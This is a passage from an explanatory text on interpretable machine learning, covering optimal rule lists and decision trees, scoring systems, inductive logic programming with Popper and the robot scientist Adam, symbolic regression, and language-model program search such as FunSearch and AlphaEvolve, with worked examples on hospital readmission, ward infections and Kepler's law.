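| The same, plus a rule that corrects one case | 7 | 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 |

The last rule gains nothing, because it costs as much as the one error it removes.

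To prove that 0.10 is the best possible score, the program has to rule out every other list. It cannot try them one by one, because 100 candidate rules can form about 6 × 10^19 ordered lists of ten. CORELS avoids most of this work by using branch and bound. It calculates a limit on how good any list in a family could be, and discards the whole family if that limit is no better than the best list found so far.

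Rule B, "is over 75", wrongly flags 15 patients. If a list starts with B, no later rule can correct these errors, because the first rule that fits a patient decides the prediction. Every such list must therefore score at least 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16, even if the rest of it is perfect. The program already has a list that scores 0.10, so it can discard all the lists that start with B without checking them. A's three errors are permanent too, so a list of K rules that starts with A scores at least 0.03 + 0.01K and can beat 0.10 only if it has six rules or fewer.

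CORELS has other shortcuts. Each rule in an optimal list must cover at least a share λ of the cases. If λ were 0.01, that would mean at least 80 of the 7,944 patients in the readmission study. If two openings contain the same rules in different orders, the program only needs to pursue the better one. If two patients have identical entries but different outcomes, any list will get at least one of them wrong, which raises the limit further.

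On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict yes.
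- Otherwise, if there are more than three priors, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

The proof covers only the training cases, the candidate rules given to the program and the chosen λ, so it does not guarantee that the list will do well on new defendants. It does show that a disappointing result was not caused by a failure of the search. If the best possible short list is poor, the user needs different columns or a different kind of model.

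GOSDT, described in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), does the same for trees, with λ multiplied by the number of leaves. Trees are harder to search than lists because both sides of every split can be split again. Once a test has divided the patients, the best subtree for one group does not depend on the other group, so GOSDT saves time by solving for each group separately. Testing age and then bed sores can produce the same group as testing them in reverse, so the program also stores each solution and reuses it. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), CART produced a tree with 16 leaves on a standard test problem called Monk 2, and GOSDT produced one with 9.

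### Points, weighted rules and curves

Three other kinds of readable model add up evidence instead of sending each patient down a single path.

A scoring system gives a whole number of points for each condition and compares the total with a threshold. A hospital might use

total = 3 × (missed appointments) + 2 × (bed sores) + 1 × (over 75)

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and flag anyone with 3 points or more. Doctors have long made up such scores by hand. A program can instead search for the points that give the lowest prediction error plus a penalty for each condition used. Restricting it to small whole numbers makes the search harder but lets a nurse do the sum in her head.

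A scoring system is still a rule, but its condition is that a sum of points reaches a threshold. The one above is equivalent to two ordinary rules: flag patients who have missed appointments, and flag those who have bed sores and are over 75. Longer scores can require many more rules. A score with ten conditions worth one point each and a threshold of five would require 252 rules of five conditions each.

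RuleFit combines rules with weights. It first grows many small trees and turns the paths in them into several hundred or more candidate rules. It then fits the formula

f(x) = b + Σ aₖrₖ(x) + Σ cⱼxⱼ

in which rₖ(x) is 1 if rule k fits the patient and 0 otherwise, xⱼ is the patient's value in column j, and b, aₖ and cⱼ are the numbers to learn. The fitting procedure charges for the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero and so removes those rules from the model. For a yes-or-no outcome, f(x) is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a return divided by the chance of no return. Suppose b is −2.0 and two rules fit a patient, one with weight 1.6 and one with −0.7. The sum is −1.1, which corresponds to a 25% risk.

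Unlike a rule list, a RuleFit model usually applies several rules to the same patient, and no single rule gives a prediction by itself. A rule with a positive weight may be there to offset another with a negative weight. The number of rules left after fitting can also be large. *SR4-Fit* (2026) extends RuleFit to produce smaller and more stable rule sets, and proposes a score for how understandable a set is, based on stability, compactness and complexity. The score deliberately excludes accuracy, so that accurate predictions cannot offset poor readability.

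The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, has no rules at all in the usual sense. It learns a curve for each column, and a surface for a few pairs of columns:

log-odds = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The program learns the curves by cycling through the columns. For each column, it fits a very small tree to the current errors using only that column, then adds a small fraction of the result to the column's curve. After thousands of rounds, each curve is the sum of many small steps. The program then does the same for the chosen pairs of columns. If b is −3.0 and a patient gets 0.9 for age, 1.4 for missed appointments and 0.3 for the combination of the two, the log-odds are their sum, −0.4, and the risk is 40%.

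An EBM is explainable because a person can plot every curve and see exactly what each column added to a prediction. A doctor who noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia could set that curve to zero, although correlated columns might still reflect part of the same pattern. But an EBM with 33 columns has 33 curves, all of which can affect every patient's predicted risk, whereas the readmission list uses a single rule to set each patient's risk.

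### How rule learning goes wrong

Numerical columns are difficult because someone has to decide where to cut them into ranges. CN2 relies on the user to do this, and many optimal methods accept only yes-or-no columns. If the risk of readmission jumps at 71 but the only available cut is at 65, the rule will wrongly flag many patients aged 66 to 70. Signs of a badly placed cut are errors that cluster beside it and better accuracy on held-out cases after relearning the model with finer cuts.

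Some programs take the shortcut of never cutting between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome, which can make the tree less accurate. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-column dataset on which this restriction lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes another approach, which is to train a large ensemble of trees first and consider only the cut points that it uses. The ensemble is opaque, but readers don't need it to understand the final tree. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) presents a method that searches the original numbers directly, but it is practical only for shallow trees, with about four tests on a path.

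A list can also grow so long that it overfits. In the 100-patient example, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 would make it worth adding the rule that corrects a single case, since that rule would then reduce the score from 0.082 to 0.073. Two warning signs are rules that cover only a handful of cases and held-out accuracy that stops rising as the list grows.

A short list may leave most people to the default. In the example, 58 of the 100 patients match neither rule, so they learn only that no rule applied to them. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that guarantee a certain level of coverage while keeping the rule set small. A list can also contain a bad rule despite high overall accuracy. In *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Němeček, Pevný and Marecek point out that a leaf with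 low accuracy gives a misleading explanation to the people who end up in it. They build trees that minimise the error of the worst leaf. Users of any rule model can look for inaccurate rules by checking each rule's held-out accuracy.

Search time limits the optimal methods. In the worst case, doubling the number of columns multiplies the work of finding the best tree of depth five by 32. Many exact programs perfect the left side of a tree before they start on the right, so stopping one early can leave a lopsided tree that is worse than C4.5's. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) describes a program that starts with the greedy tree and then tries trees that depart from it in one choice, then in more. The user can therefore stop it at any time and get a reasonable tree. Given enough time, it finds the optimal one.

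Babbar and colleagues found that in near-optimal trees, the splits near the leaves tend to be the ones a greedy program would have picked, while those near the top often are not. Their program SPLIT therefore saves time by searching all combinations of tests only for the top of the tree and assuming greedy splits below. It then improves the lower parts separately. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, with almost no loss in accuracy. A variant called LicketySPLIT looks only one test ahead at each point and took about a second. Doubling the number of columns only quadruples its work. Neither program proves that its tree is the best.

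Finally, changing a few cases can change the rules. Suppose clerks had failed to record the missed appointments of three of the 27 returning patients that A covers. A's gain would drop to 27.6, below B's 28.3, and the list would start with age instead. The program would then remove a different set of patients, so all the later rules could change. A user can check for this by relearning the list several times on random samples of the cases and comparing the results.

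A more thorough check is to examine the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method, SORTeD, that lists the sparse decision trees in this set from best to worst, but it can be slow. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much faster method, PRAXIS. Before exploring a split, PRAXIS uses a quick method based on LicketySPLIT to estimate how good the finished tree could be, and skips the split if the estimate falls outside the margin. On a dataset of 5,000 customers with 472 yes-or-no columns, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took more than 34 hours.

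Because the estimates can be too pessimistic, PRAXIS may miss some trees. Where an exact method could find the full set, PRAXIS found at least 98% of it on average. It also matched the best score on every dataset where an exact solver finished, about 50 in all. On one of them, a collection of news articles, PRAXIS took less than three minutes and the exact solver took more than 20 hours. These comparisons are impossible on datasets that exact solvers can't handle, where a fast method is most useful.

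On some datasets PRAXIS found more than a million trees within the margin. When so many trees are almost equally good, the tests in the top-ranked one are weak evidence about what drives the outcome. Users can also choose among the trees. A hospital that distrusts a tree because it treats asthma as protective can search the set for one that does not, and will know how much accuracy on the training data it would lose by switching.

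## Learning theories with background knowledge

The rule learners described so far need a table with one row per case, which works if everything relevant to a case fits in its row. The spread of an infection through a hospital does not fit this format, because whether the infection can get from one ward to another depends on the wards in between. Inductive logic programming (ILP) extends rule learning to problems like this. An ILP program learns rules written in logic, using examples and background knowledge, which consists of facts and definitions that people supply.

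### What a table cannot express

Suppose ward A sends patients to ward B, B sends patients to C, and C sends patients to D. An infection in A can then reach D. A table of pairs of wards could have one column for direct transfers, another for transfers through one other ward, and so on, but there would always be a longer chain with no column of its own. Two rules of logic cover every chain:

- reaches(X, Y) ← sends(X, Y)
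- reaches(X, Y) ← sends(X, Z), reaches(Z, Y)

The arrow means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and X, Y and Z stand for any wards. "Sends" and "reaches" are predicates, which are names of relations, and an expression such as sends(X, Y) is an atom. The second rule says that X reaches Y if X sends patients to some ward Z that reaches Y. This rule is recursive because it uses "reaches" to define "reaches", so the two rules can handle a chain of any length.

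Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, point out that one line of logic defines addition for all the natural numbers, while a table covering only n of them would need n³ columns. They also cite neural networks from 2016 that learned to add 10-digit numbers and still worked on 20 digits, but whose accuracy fell sharply on 100.

Logic also lets people give a learning system what they already know. A chemist can describe a molecule by listing its atoms and the bonds between them, then define a ring as a path of bonded atoms that returns to its start. *Learning and reasoning with graph data* gives a toy program in which a molecule causes mutations if it contains a ring of carbon atoms. Experts could write the definitions of "path" and "ring", and the system would only have to learn the rule linking carbon rings to mutations from labelled molecules.

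### The problem in logical terms

An ILP program starts with background knowledge B, some positive examples and some negative examples. It looks for a hypothesis H, which is a set of rules, such that:

- B and H together entail every positive example
- B and H together entail none of the negative examples

Statements entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the statements are true. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, add that the background knowledge B must not contradict the negative examples, and that it must not entail the positive examples by itself, because there would then be nothing to learn.

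In their example, B contains the rule that a grandfather is the father of a parent, and the facts that Henry is Jane's father and Jane is the mother of John and Alice. It does not define "parent". The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. An ILP program can propose the rule parent(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y), and both examples then follow. The program has filled a gap in the theory without any examples of parents, whereas a decision tree can only learn to predict the labelled column. The new rule is incomplete, because fathers are parents too, but nothing in the data shows this.

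### Guess, test and prune

In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced Popper, a program that solves such problems in a loop of three stages. A constraint solver generates a hypothesis, and Prolog, a logic programming language, tests it on the examples. If the hypothesis fails, Popper turns the failure into a constraint that excludes other hypotheses, and the solver tries again. Popper tries hypotheses with fewer atoms first, so the first one that passes is also one of the smallest that do.

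For the four wards, B contains the three facts about transfers. The positive examples are the six pairs in which infection can spread from the first ward to the second: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D. The other ten pairs are negative, including each ward paired with itself. Here are four of the guesses that Popper might make:

1. reaches(X, Y) ← sends(X, Y). This entails three positive pairs but misses A–C, B–D and A–D, so it is too specific. Adding conditions to a rule can only reduce what it entails, so Popper excludes all specialisations of this guess, such as the same rule with the extra condition sends(Y, Z).

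2. reaches(X, Y) ← sends(X, Z), sends(W, Y). In words, X reaches Y if X sends patients anywhere and Y receives patients from anywhere. This entails all six positive pairs but also C–B, B–B and C–C, so it is too general. Adding more rules cannot remove these errors, so Popper excludes every program that contains this rule, along with its other generalisations.

3. The first guess plus reaches(X, Y) ← sends(X, Z), sends(Z, Y). This covers chains of one or two transfers but misses A–D, so Popper excludes its specialisations.

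4. The first guess plus reaches(X, Y) ← sends(X, Z), reaches(Z, Y). This entails all six positive pairs and no negative ones, so Popper returns it.

If a guess misses a positive example and also entails a negative one, Popper excludes both its specialisations and its generalisations.

The constraints matter because there are so many possible programs. Cropper and Morel's formula gives a maximum of about 36 million for the ward problem, with at most two rules, two conditions per rule and four variables. The failure of the second guess removes more than 8,000 of them at once. Popper recognises a generalisation by comparing the text of the rules. It counts one rule as more general than another if some substitution for the first rule's variables makes all its atoms appear in the second. This check always gives an answer, whereas no algorithm can decide in every case whether one rule entails another.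 The check misses some generalisations, but Cropper and Morel prove that it never discards a correct program.

### Finding the faulty rule

Cropper and Morel named their program after Karl Popper because they see a failed hypothesis as refuted by the examples. Decades earlier, in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981), Ehud Shapiro had based his Model Inference System on Popper's method of conjectures and refutations.

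Shapiro also faced a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem had raised in 1906. When a theory with several parts makes a false prediction, logic shows that some part is wrong but not which one. Suppose a theory contains the two correct rules for "reaches" and a faulty third rule, reaches(X, Y) ← sends(Y, X), which reverses the direction. If a fifth ward, E, sends patients to C, the theory falsely predicts that infection can spread from B to E.

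Shapiro's method is to go back through the derivation and ask the user about each step. The prediction came from the recursive rule, using "B sends to C" and "C reaches E". The user confirms that B sends patients to C but denies that C reaches E. One of the recursive rule's conditions was therefore false, so that rule is not to blame. "C reaches E" came from the backwards rule, using "E sends to C", which is true. That rule derived a false conclusion from a true condition, so it is the faulty one. The method identifies the faulty rule only if somebody can answer every query correctly, and in a laboratory each answer might require an experiment.

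Whether these programs perform induction is harder to settle. The pruning fits the deductive method of testing that Karl Popper (1934) defended in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, since it discards hypotheses by deduction alone. But deduction does not explain why the program returns one surviving hypothesis rather than another. If the language allowed rules to name wards, a list of the six positive pairs would pass every test that the recursive program passes. The list has six atoms and the recursive program has five, so only the preference for small programs decides between them. This preference leads to a prediction about a fifth ward, and no test on the first four wards can justify it.

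Muggleton and De Raedt divide induction into forming a hypothesis and justifying it, and note that philosophers disagree about how to justify one. Followers of Rudolf Carnap ask how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis, while followers of Karl Popper ask only which competing hypothesis to choose.

### Inventing new concepts

Some ILP programs can add predicates that appear in neither the examples nor the background knowledge. Suppose the background contains only "father" and "mother", and the task is to learn "grandparent". Without a new predicate, this takes four rules, one for each combination, such as the father of a mother. A program that invents a predicate p needs only three:

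- p(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)
- p(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)
- grandparent(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), p(Z, Y)

A reader will see that p means "parent", but the program has no name for it. It is similar to a theoretical term in science, such as "gene" before anyone knew about DNA. Geneticists introduced that term because it made the patterns of inheritance easier to state.

In this example the new predicate only saves space. Muggleton and De Raedt describe cases where no finite set of rules in the old vocabulary is enough. They cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that additional predicates can make a finite theory possible for any set of consequences that a computer could list. But no general procedure can determine whether a given problem needs a new predicate. A shorter theory also does not show that the invented concept corresponds to anything real. Someone who shares van Fraassen's view of electrons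 could use p for its predictions and remain neutral about whether it corresponds to anything real.

### Mutagens and yeast genes

Early ILP researchers looked for problems in which structure matters. GOLEM, one of the first widely used ILP programs, learned from pairs of drugs in which one was more active than the other. One of its rules compares the chemical groups attached at particular positions, including how flexible and how easily polarised they are. Muggleton and De Raedt report a study in which using biological background knowledge and relations between parts of the molecule raised accuracy from about 70% to about 80% on a restricted version of protein structure prediction.

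The best-known test of the 1990s was to predict which chemicals cause mutations in bacteria. Ross King and colleagues gave Progol, another of Muggleton's programs, the atoms and bonds of 230 nitro compounds. Earlier researchers had divided these into 188 that suited regression and 42 that did not. On the 188, Progol's rules were as accurate as the best statistical and neural-network models, without the features an expert had designed for those models. On the other 42, Progol was significantly more accurate than regression or a neural network, though 42 compounds is a small sample and the neural networks of the time were simple.

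In *A Comparison of Nine Machine Learning Mutagenicity Models*, a later study with far more data, Helma, Schöning and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of model, including neural networks, on 8,290 compounds. All scored between 80% and 85%, which is about the rate at which different laboratories agree on the same bacterial test. This suggests that errors in the labels leave little room for any method to do better. The study did not include Progol, so it does not show how Progol would compare with these models.

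Adam, a "Robot Scientist", went further by running its own experiments. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it looked for the unknown genes that code for certain known yeast enzymes. Adam's background knowledge was a model of yeast metabolism written in logic. In early work, its makers used Progol to fill gaps in part of this model, and it rediscovered known links between genes and enzymes.

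To find new links, Adam looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched for yeast genes with similar sequences. Each match produced a hypothesis, for example that gene YER152C codes for enzyme 2.6.1.39. Adam then used the model to deduce which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast without that gene. Robot arms prepared cultures of this yeast with and without the nutrients, along with normal yeast for comparison. The system could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and each typically ran for four days.

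Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 of them with high confidence. Its makers repeated the work by hand for three of the 12 and found evidence in the literature for six more. *The Automation of Science* (2009), the original paper, reports 6.6 million growth measurements.

Adam's conclusion that gene YIL033C codes for an enzyme called glutaminase was probably wrong. Experiments with 11 nutrients seemed to confirm it, but the gene codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation, so it could not produce this explanation. Because the model was readable, its makers could identify exactly what was missing.

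Adam is better evidence for the value of a readable theory than for rule learning. Its new results were single facts about genes, not general rules, and came from sequence comparison instead of Progol. It also used a random forest, an opaque model, to analyse the growth data. Its successor, Eve, has found candidate drugs against the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*. Other groups continued to use ILP in biology. Santos, Nassif and colleagues (2012), in *Automated identification of protein-ligand interaction features using Inductive Logic Programming*, learned readable rules for how proteins bind a family of sugars.

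### Noise, search and knowledge written by hand

The original version of Popper needs examples without errors. Suppose a clerk wrongly records A–D as a negative pair. The correct recursive program now entails a negative example, so Popper rejects it. The third guess, which allows at most two transfers, fits the faulty data perfectly, so Popper could return it even though it is false.

Noise-tolerant learners accept some errors in return for a simpler theory, much as RIPPER does when it counts the bits needed for its rules and their exceptions. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) adapts Popper to do this, and *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) takes a similar approach. These methods need enough data to expose a wrong label. With four wards, the two-transfer program still looks better because it has as many atoms as the recursive one and makes no mistakes.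 With six wards in a chain and the same wrong label, the recursive program makes one mistake and the two-transfer program makes five.

Search is a bigger obstacle. Allowing a third condition per rule in the ward problem raises the maximum number of programs from 36 million to 3.9 billion. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) improves pruning by finding the smallest part of a hypothesis that is enough to make it fail. For example, if no two wards exchange patients in both directions, any rule that requires such an exchange is useless, whatever its other conditions. Large datasets remain difficult, and Nössig, Hell and Moser (2023), in *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning*, consider modern ILP systems unsuitable for them and use FOIL and RIPPER instead. When their rule learners disagree, a neural network or another opaque model decides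 which one to follow, so the user can read the chosen rule but not the reason it was chosen.

Popper cannot learn "reaches" at all if the background knowledge leaves out "sends", but adding relations in case they prove useful enlarges the search. In the ward problem, with two conditions per rule, one more two-place relation raises the number of programs from 36 million to 177 million. Adam's mistake about YIL033C shows that experts can also leave out something they don't realise is important.

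### Combining logic with neural networks

One way to handle noise is to learn rules the way a neural network learns its weights. A program called ∂ILP gives each candidate rule a weight and replaces "true" and "false" with values between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, and a person can then read off the rules with the highest weights. A wrong label shifts the weights slightly instead of eliminating the correct rule. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) describes ∂ILP as more robust to mislabelled examples than traditional ILP. However, ∂ILP needs a finite list of background facts, so unlike Popper, it cannot use a general definition of addition.

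Newer systems extract rules from networks more accurately. *ANDRE* (2026) reports a program that recovered fully accurate rules on ten classic ILP tasks, a result that ∂ILP and another neural method, NeuralLP, did not match. An earlier neural system, DFORL, also had a perfect score, so these tasks are now too easy to separate the best methods. Some researchers restrict a network's weights to make it readable. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes a design in which the weights leading into each unit add up to 1, so a person can interpret them as the conditions of a rule.

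Images and raw measurements pose another problem, because ILP needs symbols such as "cube" or "red". According to *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026), some hybrids use a trained object-recognition network to supply these symbols, while others learn directly from the numbers. If a network supplies the symbols, the rules can be readable and the result still wrong because the network mistook a cylinder for a cube. In such hybrids, the rules accurately explain only the steps after the network has produced the symbols.

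*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) compares ILP with neural networks on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects that hidden rules sort into classes. The results on the test pictures were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multimodal language model (Qwen-7B) classifying directly | 51.6% |
| The same model forming a rule without ILP | 35.9% |
| The same model with an ILP program forming the rule | 81.9% |
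| NEUMANN, a neural-symbolic hybrid, without pretraining | 68.2% |
| NEUMANN with pretraining | 97.4% |

Adding ILP greatly improved the language model's accuracy, but only when the ILP program was Metagol, which gave 81.9%. With Popper, accuracy was 46.7%, lower than when the model classified the pictures directly, and a third program, ILASP, ran out of time. The most accurate system was a pretrained hybrid, so the comparison favours combining the two approaches over using either alone.

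Language models can also supply some of the knowledge that experts used to write by hand. In *ADVENT* (2026), an ILP program alone learned at most six of nine poker concepts, and none when the encoding did not depend on the positions of the cards. In that harder setting, predicates that language models invented led to success 58% of the time. The rate rose to 80% when Prolog checked each attempt and the model revised it, and to 73% when the model criticised its own work instead.

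Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, kept Popper's loop but replaced the constraint solver with a language model, which proposes three hypotheses at a time. Prolog tests them and reports which examples they got wrong. With each of three language models, the system solved all 30 tasks from Popper's own benchmark collection, as Popper did. It took 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper, but each round was much slower, so the average task took 334 to 1,632 seconds, compared with 82 for Popper. The language-model version is also not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists.

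To check whether the models had recognised the problems from their training data, Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name with a meaningless label, such as "p1" for "parent". The system still solved all 30 tasks, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average. The models therefore did not depend on the names, although they could still have recognised familiar problems by their structure.

One task was to learn rules for working out which variables in a computer program can refer to the same data. It had no negative examples, so no hypothesis could count as too general. Popper's answer relied on coincidences in the background facts and would have failed on larger programs. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the four correct rules, which are in textbooks. Another, GPT 5.4 Pro, broke a correct rule while trying to shorten it, and the result still passed every test. Gemini's answer could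 not have come from the examples alone, so it must have used something from its training as background knowledge. Nobody can read through that knowledge to see what it includes or leaves out, as they can with the facts and definitions in B.

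## Searching for formulas and programs

The recursive rules in the ward problem give a yes-or-no answer for each pair of wards. Many scientific laws relate quantities instead. For example, a planet's distance from the sun determines the length of its year. Some learning programs search for laws like this and return an equation, while others return code. A person can read and run either one, even if the program that found it is opaque.

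### Rediscovering Kepler's third law

In 1977 Langley, in *BACON*, described a program that looks for simple laws like those of the early physicists. The BACON programs rely on a few rules of thumb:

- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, consider their product.
- If a quantity is the same in every case, propose that as a law.

Take four planets, with distance from the sun (D) in multiples of the Earth's distance and the period of the orbit (P) in years:

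| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for all four planets to within 0.3%. If the program tolerates that much rounding error, it reports the law that Kepler published in 1619.

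*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a later version that also rediscovered the ideal gas law. It could run several experiments and relate their results. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume equals a constant that depends on the temperature. The program could treat the constants from different temperatures as a new column of data and look for a law that connects them to temperature.

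The search itself is not very hard. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, researchers gave 14 people data equivalent to Kepler's without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found the law and a fifth came close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Kepler had more to do than BACON, which was given the distances and periods. He had to work out the planets' distances, which was possible only because he accepted Copernicus's sun-centred system, and he had to suspect that distance and period were the quantities to compare.

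Langley and Zytkow distinguish descriptive laws, such as the gas law, from explanatory theories, such as the account of a gas as a mass of colliding balls. BACON finds only descriptive laws. Newton later explained Kepler's. For a circular orbit, the sun's gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the planet turning:

GM/D² = 4π²D/P², and therefore D³/P² = GM/4π²

Here G is a constant of nature and M is the mass of the sun. The "constant" in BACON's law therefore depends on the mass of the body at the centre, but the table of planets contains no evidence of this. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so someone who applied the value 1 to Jupiter's moons would predict periods about 32 times too short.

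### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is the task of finding a formula that fits a table of numbers when nobody has fixed its form in advance. PySR, an open-source program for this task, imitates evolution. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes a loop with three stages, which runs on several populations of formulas at once:

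1. Evolve. The program takes some of the better formulas and changes them at random, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. It also swaps parts between formulas. From D × D and 2 + √D it could make D × √D.
2. Simplify. It rewrites D + D + D as 3 × D.
3. Optimise. It adjusts the constants to reduce the error. Without this stage it might discard a formula that has the right form but the wrong constants.

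As in CORELS, the user has to trade accuracy against size:

score = error + λ × size

The size is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula. Since nobody knows the best λ beforehand, the program returns a list with the most accurate formula it found at each size, and drops any formula that a smaller one beats. For the four planets, with P as the output, the list might be:

| Formula for P | Size | Typical error in years |
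|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.200 |
| 1.10 × D | 3 | 0.172 |
| D × √D | 4 | 0.00026 |
| 0.9999 × D × √D | 6 | 0.00023 |

The best straight line, 1.46 × D − 0.39, is missing because it has five symbols and an error of 0.059, and a shorter formula is more accurate. Going from three symbols to four divides the error by more than 600, while adding two more barely reduces it. A steep drop followed by a plateau is a good sign that the formula at the end of the drop has captured the pattern and that longer ones are fitting noise. Here that formula, the third, is Kepler's law again, and the 0.9999 fits only the rounding in the table.

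### When a short formula means nothing

Symbolic regression is most likely to recover a true law when the table has the right columns, the law can be written briefly with the available operations, and the data are precise and cover a wide range. Suppose astronomers knew only of bodies between 0.9 and 1.1 times the Earth's distance. Within that range, the line 1.5 × D − 0.5 differs from D × √D by less than 0.004 years, so slightly noisy data would not be enough to tell them apart. But for Saturn, at a distance of 9.54, the line gives a period of 13.8 years, while the real period is 29.5 years.

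A formula can also fit a wide range by coincidence. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, roughly follow D = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. The formula passed two tests on new data. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is at 19.2, and the formula gives 19.6. In 1801 another astronomer found the asteroid Ceres at 2.8, the formula's value for n = 3, where no planet was known. But Neptune is at 30.1, and the formula gives 38.8. Nobody has found an accepted mechanism behind the formula, and many astronomers consider it a coincidence. Kepler's law, by contrast, correctly gives Neptune a period of 165 years.

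### Programs written by language models

Random changes work reasonably well on formulas, but they usually break computer programs. Language models can propose more sensible changes. In the FunSearch system (Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, January 2024), a language model rewrote short programs and separate code scored them.

One of FunSearch's problems was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and three points are on a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, and the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

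FunSearch did this by evolving a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed procedure then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. Because the result was code, people could learn from it. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the program, restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got a better result.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, develops the same idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs, a language model that "mutates" the better ones, and an evaluator that the user typically provides. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives the steps in more detail:

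1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and the evaluator.
2. The system draws programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles and scores the new programs, and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

To keep the database from filling with near-copies, the system can maintain separate populations, or store the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), people have used AlphaEvolve for scheduling in data centres, matrix multiplication and circuit design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

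People still contribute a great deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A high score means only that a program did well on what the evaluator measures. If the evaluator ignores length, the winning program may be so long and tangled that it is no easier to follow than a neural network.

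Researchers have applied the same loop to equations. The language model writes the form of an equation as a short program with blanks for the constants, and an ordinary fitting routine fills them in. A model trained on physics textbooks can propose a term for air resistance immediately, whereas random changes might take a long time to produce one. Famous laws make poor tests of this method, because a model given columns called "distance" and "orbital period" can repeat Kepler's law from memory. Researchers can hide the names, as Benterki and colleagues did with their logic problems, or invent laws that no textbook contains.

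### Programs and direct answers on ARC puzzles

ARC, a test devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A system can write a program for the rule and run it, or a neural network can predict the new grid without stating any rule, so researchers can use ARC to compare the two approaches.

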